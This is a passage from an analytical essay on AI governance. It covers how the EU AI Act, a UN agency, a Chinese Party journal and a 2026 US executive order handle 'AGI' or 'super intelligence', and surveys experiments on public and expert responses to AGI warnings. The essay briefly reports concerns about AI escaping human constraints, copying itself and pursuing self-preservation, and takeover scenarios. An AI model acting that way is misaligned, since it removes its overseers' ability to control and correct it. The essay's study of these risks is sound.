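Researchers' memories of ridicule come mostly from conferences and meetings, where people speak spontaneously. Officials choose the words of a law or government report more carefully and expect opponents to read them. Their wording is therefore useful evidence of when mentioning AGI became acceptable, though a law can omit the term for reasons other than embarrassment.

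### Rules that work without the word

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses the term "general-purpose AI" for a model that displays "significant generality", can competently do a wide range of tasks, and can be built into many kinds of product. No rule in the Act depends on AGI, and a model that writes essays, computer code and recipes can qualify as general-purpose even if professionals do all three better.

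Developers of some of these models have extra duties because the models pose what the Act calls "systemic risk". This group includes models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Abilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it.

A developer can estimate this figure before training. A common rule of thumb for language models is *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. With 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, *C* is about 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. With 400 billion parameters and the same amount of text, it is about 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is well above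 it.

Suppose a company trains the larger model to sell in Europe. The rule then binds it as follows:

1. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.
2. The company may argue that this model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument.
3. Unless the Commission accepts it, the company must test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against hackers.
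4. If the company neglects these duties, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

No step requires anyone to decide whether the model is AGI or how soon AGI will come. A founder's duties are the same whether they expect AGI next year or think it impossible.

The Act's preamble mentions some of the dangers that others associate with AGI, including models that copy themselves or train other models, and problems in keeping AI under control and in line with human intentions. Legislators who disagreed about AGI could still vote for the same text, so the Act's omission of AGI is only weak evidence that they found the idea ridiculous.

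Legal scholar Schuett argues in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) that lawmakers should not use the term "AI" to define what a regulation covers, because it includes programs that pose very different risks, such as one that plays games and one that diagnoses eye diseases. He recommends that lawmakers start from the risk they want to reduce and then name its main causes. A cause might be a technical approach such as reinforcement learning, an application such as facial recognition, or a capability such as physically interacting with the environment.

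Schuett drew six requirements for legal definitions from European and American law and from good legislative practice. The US Supreme Court, for example, held in 1926 that a law is invalid if people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". He then rated existing definitions of AI against the six. The same requirements bring out the strengths and weaknesses of the EU's threshold:

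| A definition should | Schuett on definitions of AI | The threshold of 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out what needs no regulation | Fail, because they cover harmless game-playing programs | Leaves out most AI, but could catch a large, harmless model |
| Include everything that needs regulation | Some fail, because a self-driving car that can't reliably spot pedestrians doesn't achieve its goals and so wouldn't count | Misses dangerous models that took less computing to train |
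| Be precise | Fail, because many rely on human intelligence, which is itself in dispute | Does well, though companies must decide which training runs to count |
| Be understandable | Debatable | Debatable, since few people know the unit |
| Be practicable | Debatable | Does well, because developers keep the necessary records |
| Survive technical progress | Pass | Does badly unless officials update the number |

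"AGI" would be an even less precise legal term than "AI", because experts already disagree about whether existing models qualify. If a company were accused of building AGI without permission, both sides could find distinguished experts to testify for them. A law based on the term might also apply too late, since it would impose no duties until someone had built the kind of system that worried lawmakers.

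The AI Act only partly follows Schuett's advice. It still applies to "AI systems", and he quotes an early draft of the Act as an example of the wording he opposes. "Significant generality" is hardly clearer than "general intelligence", so the Commission has issued guidance that uses a second figure, 10²³ operations, as one sign that a model is general-purpose. Both figures measure the computing used to train a model, which is an imperfect guide to what it can do. As training methods improve, developers need less computing to achieve the same abilities, so a fixed number will miss a growing share of capable models. The Commission can change the number or designate a model that falls below it, but designating a model requires judging its abilities or reach.

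The Act's definition also leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. Some of the most alarming forecasts concern models used this way, to speed up AI research inside the company that built them.

A government can order tests without a view on how near AGI is, but to decide how many workers to retrain or how urgently to seek a treaty, it needs some idea of what AI will be able to do, and when. Research agendas that ask governments to prepare for AGI are mostly about decisions that need such a forecast.

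### Texts that name AGI

By 2025 a United Nations agency was using the term AGI. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which coordinates radio frequencies and technical standards, has a section on AGI, existential risk and social resilience. It gives the usual definition and reports that opinions on when or whether AGI will arrive "diverge sharply". On one side it cites Demis Hassabis, who thought AGI could be five to ten years away, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who suggested it might come before 2030. On the other it cites the 2023 survey that gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, and an Apple study in which AI models faltered as problems became more complex.

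The passage is good evidence that AGI had become acceptable in this setting, because the ITU treats it as a normal topic with two sides. It is weaker evidence of what the agency's staff or member states believed, because an official report can pass on the judgement of a small community without endorsing or checking it. The passage collects other people's opinions, and one of its sources is a review of forecasts that Todd wrote for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that considers AI one of the world's most pressing problems. It also leaves out the 2023 survey's much later date for the full automation of labour.

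In the same year, the White House published a national plan for AI that left AGI out. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025), an opinion piece, praised the plan as thorough but complained that it didn't address AGI or superintelligence. A report that surveys opinions can mention AGI with few consequences, while a plan for government action commits officials to doing something about whatever it names. This makes it hard to identify a single year in which AGI became respectable, even though Toner was already discussing it with senators in 2024.

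Outsiders have also tried to get the UN to address AGI. In 2025, an expert panel urged the General Assembly to hold a special session on it. The panel's chair, Jerome Glenn, leads the Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future. In Di Berardo (2026), *Navigating the AGI transition and the rise of the Synthetic Society*, Glenn describes progress towards a UN-brokered agreement and "quiet moves" towards a deal in which the United States and China would regulate their race. He sees signs that superintelligence is already emerging and thinks little time is left to prepare for it.

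Di Berardo's summary of the talk doesn't describe these signs, so it offers little evidence that Glenn is right. The Millennium Project isn't a UN body. Its work suggests that campaigners now expect diplomats to listen to a proposal with "AGI" in the title. But the largest AI power has rejected international control of the technology, so reaching an agreement may take far more than getting diplomats to listen.

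In November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, went further than the ITU. Its essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

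A Party journal is unlikely to print such a warning by accident, so the subject must have become acceptable to its editors. But the essay doesn't commit the government to anything, and it appeared when China could gain by looking more responsible than the United States, which had just rejected global control. Sincere fear and diplomatic advantage could each explain the warning, and readers outside the Party can't easily tell which mattered more.

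### The American order on "super intelligence"

The US government still used conventional terms in June 2026, when Trump signed an executive order that appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that US documents, "and hopefully the world's", would now call the technology "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. One outlet quoted him as saying, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins." Stan (2026) reports in *Trump tells the UN that AI is now 'super intelligence'* that Trump also promised to encourage the technology, rejected global control of it, and claimed a large lead over China.

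Trump then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social media site, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that "super intelligence" got 65% of more than 50,000 votes. On 29 September, a week after the speech, he signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House (2026) published as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*.

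The order directs executive departments and agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. They also "will not acknowledge" the old terms "in any applicable setting", as quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a web page that tracks the change. The order sets no deadline.

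The law firm Wiley described the executive order's limits in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Agencies must comply only to the "maximum extent permitted by law", and existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and any changes to the existing definition of AI. Until Congress acts, "Super Intelligence" covers whatever federal law already counts as AI, and Dickey's *AI by any other name?* describes the immediate change as linguistic.

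Trump's order binds only the executive branch. The day after he signed it, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for a leading language model that had reached, or come close to, "the high bar of super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). On 8 October Trump wrote that the White House considered anyone who used the old term "THE ENEMY", but he didn't say what would happen to such people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ is ‘the enemy’*).

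Agencies interpreted the order differently. The Justice Department told its staff to use the new term in court filings "when appropriate". A State Department cable extended it to emails, speeches and official titles, but left legal language and historical records unchanged (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order applied the term retroactively, referring to the previous administration's "SI policies", a name that administration never used. In December, Giella found that half of 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence" still had "AI" in their names.

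The order justifies the change by saying that the technology has far exceeded what people imagined when they coined "artificial intelligence", and that the new name better captures its "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities". The fact sheet adds that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking. Bender has long objected that "AI" was itself a marketing term, but she would be unlikely to consider the new name an improvement.

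Some commentators suspect another motive. Stan cites Lance Ulanoff of TechRadar, who argued that the real message of the UN speech was that Trump didn't want the technology regulated, at home or abroad. There is plenty of evidence for that policy. Kratsios told the UN Security Council the next day that governments should avoid new international structures that could hold back innovation. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, when the White House presented the order, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

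But the administration's policy doesn't fully explain the new word, because it could have opposed regulation without renaming anything. Trump may simply have liked the word. He had already renamed a gulf and a lake. The change also appealed to businesspeople. Elon Musk said his AI company's name would change to SpaceXSI, and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, told Fox News that "artificial" was "not a very flattering thing". Trump has also used the new name to express some caution. "Sometimes it might be too super," he said on 4 December. "We have to be a little bit careful with that."

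### One name for existing and hypothetical machines

Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'* that Trump's new name for AI was already "an existing term of art". Since Bostrom's book, most people who discuss superintelligence have meant AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Current models beat most experts in parts of mathematics, but Epoch's experiment suggests that they still struggle with some open-ended research.

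The order gives this grand term a much broader official meaning. It borrows from a statute that defines AI as a machine-based system that can, given objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Spam filters and the programs that recommend shows on streaming services both fit this definition. Schuett had criticised similar definitions as too broad.

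The confusion makes some policy proposals hard to describe. Six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence and creating a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Their proposal depends on distinguishing the kind of AI they would ban from the rest. A federal official summarising it in the required vocabulary would have to use "super intelligence" both for the banned kind and for AI in general. Writing the banned kind as one word would separate the two meanings in print, but not in speech.

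A shared name also makes a bad argument easier to miss:

1. Researchers warned that superintelligence could cause a catastrophe.
2. The government has used super intelligence for years without a catastrophe.
3. The researchers were therefore wrong.

The first statement refers to a machine that exceeds people at nearly everything, and the second refers to a category that includes spam filters. The same mistake could also needlessly alarm a reader who had heard the warnings and then learned that the Energy Department was spending money on super intelligence. In *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, Mills (2026) complains more generally that the label conflates a theoretical future state with products already on sale.

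Using "superintelligence" for existing chatbots makes both the speculative and the engineering-target positions harder to state. A sceptic who says superintelligence doesn't exist now seems to deny that chatbots exist, and someone who thinks it is three years away has to explain to an official that they don't mean the system on the department's website. Both would do better to describe what the machine can do, as Schuett recommends for laws. The phrase "AI that can run a research laboratory without human help" is clumsy, but it means the same thing in Washington and Sacramento.

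The order could still lead to a clearer distinction. If Congress adopted a definition close to Lieu's, "SI" would apply only to the most capable systems, and federal law would have a separate category for them for the first time. Somebody would then have to decide when a system was close enough to superintelligence to count, a problem the EU avoided with its threshold.

### What an official's choice of words reveals

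The wording of an official document is better evidence of its writers' opinions when they were free to choose other words. The ITU could have left AGI out of its report, and Qiushi's editors could have refused to print a warning about human survival. US federal employees who write "Super Intelligence" are under orders to use the term. On 2 October the government's website AI.gov used "AI" 45 times and did not use "Super Intelligence", and by 29 October "AI" had disappeared from it, according to Inside the Suits. Word counts could therefore give the false impression that American officials came to believe in superintelligence that month, when they were only following an instruction.

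Within federal agencies, the order also reverses the old stigma attached to the word "superintelligence". By October 2026 the embarrassing term there was "artificial intelligence", which California's agencies had orders to keep using. The change reflects the president's power over his staff and isn't evidence that superintelligence is near, since the order applies the new name to everything that federal law already counted as AI.

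Money, staff and legal duties are better evidence of a government's concern about advanced AI than the names it uses. Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It also includes the vice president and the treasury secretary, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Giving senior people responsibility for the subject may indicate real concern, although the task force could spend its time on ordinary AI, which it now has to call "super intelligence" too.

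On the day of the order, the heads of Google, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed a separate accord (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). They promised internal controls, outside assessments of those controls and board oversight, covering risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mills notes that it has no means of legal enforcement. A company that breaks its promises faces no fine, whereas one that breaks the EU's rules for general-purpose AI can be fined 3% of its turnover. The EU rules do this without requiring anyone to say that AGI or superintelligence is coming.

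## Experiments and surveys on how audiences respond to AGI warnings

US officials now write "Super Intelligence" because the president ordered them to, so their wording is weak evidence of whom they believe. Experiments that show different warnings to randomly chosen groups and compare their reactions can provide better evidence. But most of these experiments measured concern about AI or willingness to act, not trust in the person giving the warning, so they are only indirect evidence of researchers' credibility.

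### Whether warnings distract people from present harms

Critics often complain that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harm AI already does. In 2023, Nature's editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a demand that the philosopher Huw Price disputes in *Big bang, low bar*. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* describes one version of the complaint, that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and that these distract from today's harms. It replies that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry, and that hype doesn't necessarily distract anyone.

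Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that warnings of existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across topics.

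Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines. "Significant" means the result remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Rating | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, significant (Study 1) | +0.25, significant |
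| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

If the existential headlines distracted people, the numbers in the last three rows should be negative, but only one is. That result narrowly missed significance after correcting for multiple tests. The correction was needed because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines did nothing. The negative result did not reappear in the larger Study 3, but that study had no British participants, so it can't rule out an effect limited to Britain.

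The headlines moved people about a quarter of a point towards thinking AI could cause a catastrophe, but people in every group still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. Gilardi concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

This is good evidence against the claim that a single exposure to alarming news makes people care less about bias or jobs. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of such news. People could also raise one rating without lowering another, whereas a funder with a fixed budget has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result does not show what happens to funding or regulators' attention. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, from feelings about AI to support for a petition, but not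 trust in whoever gave the warning. Their result helps a researcher's credibility only by weakening the accusation that people who talk about extinction make the public neglect everything else.

Longer warnings can change other opinions about AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards the readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make it safe. The evidence for the first change was overwhelming. For the change in confidence about testing, the data were about 37 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they hadn't, but the questions about testing differed before and after the reading, which could explain part of the change.

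The same readers' answers about losing control of AI were inconclusive, which is surprising because they had just read several pages about that kind of danger. Their views on how much blame developers deserve when AI causes harm also didn't change. A warning can therefore make people gloomier about AI in general without persuading them of its main claim. *Paper Summary* describes an earlier study of Americans and Dutch people in which materials such as a video of Elon Musk's warnings raised awareness of the risk but did not increase support for involving the military in AI development.

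### Belief and action

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Each respondent did this 15 times and typically saw each message about three times.

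Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. According to the paper's summary, existential risk came last "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was second worst for some groups and fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

Three messages are a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One odd message, in which a good AI therapist made the speaker doubt what was real, was enough to lower the average for mental health. A better warning about extinction might have scored higher, although the researchers found that theme generally mattered more than style.

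The method also compares messages only with one another, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had persuaded people to act. People can rank a warning last even when they fully trust the experts behind it, because other messages give them a better reason to act.

Low mobilisation can have many causes besides disbelief. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. All of this can happen even when people think the speaker is competent. In polls they cite, about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. But the public also thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, and they suggest that films make an AI takeover seem like something for superheroes to deal with. If that is right, some of the low score does reflect a lack of credibility,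 but the experiment can't show how much.

The high score for jobs may not lead to much action either. In focus groups, people worried about AI taking their jobs but rarely connected this with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Nobody in the test had to sign anything. The result is most useful to campaigners, including those who wrote the paper, who accept that AI could cause human extinction and want the public to demand regulation. A researcher advising a legislative committee needs a few officials to find the advice competent, but doesn't need broad public support.

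### Stated dates and trust in AI scientists

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang came closest to testing how a near date changes the effect of a warning. In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to threaten a wide range of jobs, with the date given as 2026, 2030 or 2060 depending on the group. The control group saw no date. According to the abstract of *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation, or retraining. Taken together, the three forecasts made people more concerned about technological unemployment but didn't change the policies they wanted.

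*People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (UC Merced, 2025) reported that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggested that people might have found 2060 more credible than a claim of imminent disruption, but they didn't test the forecasts' credibility. The result also doesn't establish that the 2060 forecast raised worry more than the others did, because two groups can barely differ from each other even when only one differs significantly from the control group.

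Americans may not have had settled views about AGI timelines that a warning of a near date would have contradicted. In 2023 surveys by the Sentience Institute, the median American expected AI with "general intelligence" within two years and superintelligence within five (*Public opinion on AI safety*). Yet in spring 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, the public's median answer was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). The questions are too different to show that the public changed its mind, but the answers suggest that many people have no firm opinion about dates, or that "general intelligence" sounds easier to them than day-long programming tasks.

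The evidence on vocabulary is also indirect. In their main experiment, Hou and colleagues gave 718 people descriptions of language models or of the systems that recommend films and products. Some descriptions used human terms, such as how models "think and make the decisions they do", and others used mechanical terms for the same systems. The wording made little or no difference to opinions of AI. This is some reason to expect that replacing "AGI" with another term would matter less than changing the claim. But the word "think" hasn't been ridiculed as "AGI" has, and the experiment measured opinions of the technology, not of the writer.

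Trust in AI and trust in AI researchers can move in opposite directions, since someone who believes a researcher's warning may trust AI less. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) studied how news about AI affects trust in AI. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) surveyed national samples of Americans about AI scientists. On a scale from 1 to 5, AI scientists scored 3.65 for competence in 2025, not far below the 3.91 for scientists in general. For trustworthiness, they scored 2.97, compared with 3.56 for scientists in general. Their worst score, 2.33, was for unintended consequences.

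Americans therefore seem to doubt AI scientists' judgement and motives more than their ability. This distrust might hurt or help a governance researcher who warns about AGI, depending on whether the audience sees the researcher as one of the people building AI or as someone keeping watch on them. AI scientists did have one advantage over climate scientists, in that opinions of them depended much less on politics. Liberals rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did in 2025, while the gap for climate scientists was 1.32 points in 2023.

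### Local officials and AI researchers

Governance researchers are often less interested in the public's views than in those of officials and other experts. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in spring 2022, and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

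Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. Officials also became more pessimistic about AI's effects over the rest of the century. In 2022, 37% expected a good overall effect and 35% a bad one. By 2023, 22% expected a good effect and 55% a bad one.

These changes don't show that warnings about AGI persuaded anyone. Officials had seen both a striking new product and a great deal of news about it, and Hatz and colleagues can't separate the effects of the two. The risks that most officials expected were also familiar, such as more surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%). Officials could want rules on data privacy, as 80% did, without taking AGI seriously.

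The survey's best evidence about credibility is that, across both years, 52% of officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt well enough informed. Officials who feel poorly informed probably depend heavily on an adviser's reputation. But 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make such decisions in the next few years, so many had little reason to look for an adviser. Hatz and colleagues didn't study federal officials, who have more staff and hear from more lobbyists.

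Many AI researchers don't know the arguments about AGI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience or graduate training in machine learning. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that some goals, such as self-preservation, would be useful to AI systems whose other goals are very different. People who knew less about such ideas tended to be less worried. Among those who knew "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

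Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. The correlation fits that explanation, but it also fits others, including that people's existing opinions affect what they learn. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about instrumental convergence than people who think the worry is silly.

A third factor, such as working in AI safety, could also produce both knowledge and concern. Field's sample included about ten AI safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship in Cambridge that Field also attended. In a hypothetical sample of 110 people, ten are safety researchers who all know a term and are worried. Of the other 100 people, 20 know the term and 80 don't, and exactly half of each group are worried. Overall, 20 of the 30 people who know the term are worried (67%), compared with 40 of the 80 who don't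 (50%). This correlation would come entirely from including the researchers, whose job requires both the knowledge and the concern.

The correlations are also modest. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in that belief. A sceptic could also apply Field's explanation to the safety researchers, who knew somewhat less about several standard topics in machine learning, and argue that their alarm might come from unfamiliarity with engineering.

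In one part of the survey, Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four texts: an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that didn't mention AGI. Participants then rated how plausible and convincing the text was. Russell's excerpt was rated highest, but the differences weren't statistically significant, and none of the texts clearly changed people's beliefs.

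This is one of the few attempts to measure whether experts find a warning convincing, but only 87 people got as far as rating a text, or about 22 per text. If their ratings varied as much as their other answers did, Field could have reliably detected only a very large effect, a difference of about one point on the five-point scale. The written comments are more revealing. One participant objected to the method of predicting the future from a graph: "Anyone with a scientific brain knows that you simply cannot do that." This suggests that an author who extrapolates a trend should explain why it might continue.

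Surveys of experts also give different impressions depending on the question. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers suggested that most weren't worried about an existential threat. These results are compatible, because a catastrophe can fall far short of extinction, and people can think a subject deserves attention without being worried about it. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, so those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

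### The "crying wolf" argument

Even if a near date persuades people now, it could discredit the speaker later. Written out, the argument runs:

1. Some governance researchers rest their proposals on the claim that AGI will arrive by a particular date.
2. The date will probably pass without AGI.
3. Officials and the public will notice, and will trust those researchers less.
4. They will then ignore later warnings, including correct ones.
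5. Governance researchers should therefore avoid relying on near dates.

In 2023, when prominent scientists and company heads were signing statements about extinction, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh worried that people might stop listening to warnings just as the real danger began. He thought that AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away, though he couldn't rule out an earlier date. He imagined people looking back from 2028, when AI would have brought useful products and the harms that its present-day critics had predicted, but no catastrophe. Politicians who had risked their reputations on the issue would then look foolish.

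He didn't conclude that the publicity was a mistake. He advised people who warned about extinction to say plainly that nobody knew the date, and to work with researchers who study present harms on measures both groups wanted, such as outside evaluation and legal liability. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, similarly warns in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* of a "boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive".

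The second premise is less secure than it was in 2023, since several forecasters now expect AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027 or soon after. There is little direct evidence for the third and fourth premises, which are about audiences. The AI winters suggest that missed dates can lead to funding cuts, but the funding later returned, and the broken promises came from people building AI, not those who wanted to govern it. Ó hÉigeartaigh also accepted that audiences might be forgiving if AI kept doing impressive things, and it has. But people who use AI every day without coming to harm may conclude that the warnings were wrong.

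One reply is that how much credibility a forecaster should lose when AGI doesn't arrive depends on the probability they gave. Suppose an official thinks a forecaster and a sceptic are equally likely to be right. The forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and the sceptic gives it 2%. If 2027 ends without AGI, the official should lower the forecaster's chance of being right from 50% to about 42%. If the forecaster had said 90%, that chance should fall to about 9%. Most of the loss of credibility therefore comes from overconfidence, and a cautious forecaster can keep some credibility after several such misses.

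Audiences may overlook the probability attached to a forecast. A journalist can easily turn "a 30% chance by 2027" into "AGI by 2027". Many readers of *AI 2027* will remember its title better than its authors' later median dates. Forecasters who want credit for their uncertainty should state it prominently.

A government that waits for certainty can also lose money. Suppose that preparing for an emergency costs $1 billion, that it prevents a $20 billion loss if the emergency comes, and that one warning in ten is right. Over ten warnings, a government that always prepares can expect to spend $10 billion and save $20 billion, even though nine of the warnings will probably be false. But the savings depend on officials continuing to respond. If they give up after three false alarms, there is a 73% chance that the first three warnings will all be false, and that officials will spend $3 billion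 for nothing and then ignore the real emergency. Advocates therefore have a reason to save their most urgent warnings for the strongest evidence, even if every weaker warning is justified on its own.

Successful preparation can make a warning look false. Programmers spent years fixing software that would have misread the year 2000, and when little went wrong, some people decided the danger had been imaginary. Requests for precautions can also be mistaken for failed predictions. Asking for tests of every very large model doesn't imply that the next one will be dangerous, just as a fire inspection doesn't imply that the building is about to burn.

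Researchers can also avoid relying on dates in much of their work by tying rules to what models can do or by proposing measures that are useful on any timeline, such as Toner's whistleblower protections. But proposals without deadlines are easy to postpone, and some decisions need a forecast anyway. The crying wolf argument is therefore persuasive against basing a proposal on one confident date, but it is a poor reason to delay preparing.

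### An experiment on researchers' credibility

No published experiment appears to have tested whether using the word "AGI" or changing a forecast's date affects trust in the researcher. Menon and Zhang varied the date but measured worry and policy preferences, while Walter and colleagues measured trust without varying what the scientists said. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, a 2018 study from outside AI, offers a model for such an experiment. It examined how scientists' statements about risk affect their perceived credibility.

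A suitable experiment could use a one-page policy brief in which a fictional researcher recommends that companies report serious AI accidents. Every participant would read the same recommendation and the same account of the researcher's career. The justification would vary across six versions, which would refer either to "AGI" or to "AI that can do most paid work" and say that this might arrive by 2028, by 2045, or at some unknown time.

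Participants would then rate the researcher's competence, trustworthiness and bias, using questions like those of Walter and colleagues. They would separately say whether they believed the forecast, supported the recommendation, and would want the researcher to advise their own organisation. These questions need to be separate because an official might reject the forecast but still trust the researcher, or agree with the recommendation but not want to consult the researcher again.

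The experiment would need about 565 people per version, or nearly 3,400 in all, to detect a difference of 0.2 points on a five-point scale between any two versions, assuming answers varied about as much as those in Field's survey. Researchers could easily recruit that many members of the public, but not that many officials. With 500 local officials, about as many as Hatz and colleagues reached each year, they could compare two versions and reliably detect a difference of 0.3 points. They should still include officials, scholars and funders, because a term that one group scoffs at may seem normal to another.

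A second experiment could test the crying wolf argument without waiting for another date to pass. Participants would read a new warning from a researcher, along with one of three accounts of what the researcher said in 2023: that AGI would arrive by 2025, that it had a 20% chance of arriving by 2025, or that nobody could name a date. If trust fell only after the flat prediction, stating a probability would be a good way for researchers to protect their credibility. If it fell equally after the 20% forecast, they would have a stronger reason to leave dates out of their proposals. Menon and Zhang could run a version outside the laboratory, since some of their participants read in 2024 that AI would threaten their jobs by 2026. If those participants can still be reached in January 2027, Menon and Zhang could ask them whether they remember the forecast and would believe another one.

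## What each framing leads governance researchers to study

Some researchers may avoid questions about AGI because they fear losing credibility. Others avoid them because many of these questions matter only if AGI is near. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 might study how countries could agree to stop building it, while one who doubts that it will ever come would have little use for the answer and might instead study hiring software that discriminates against older applicants.

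### An agenda for AGI soon

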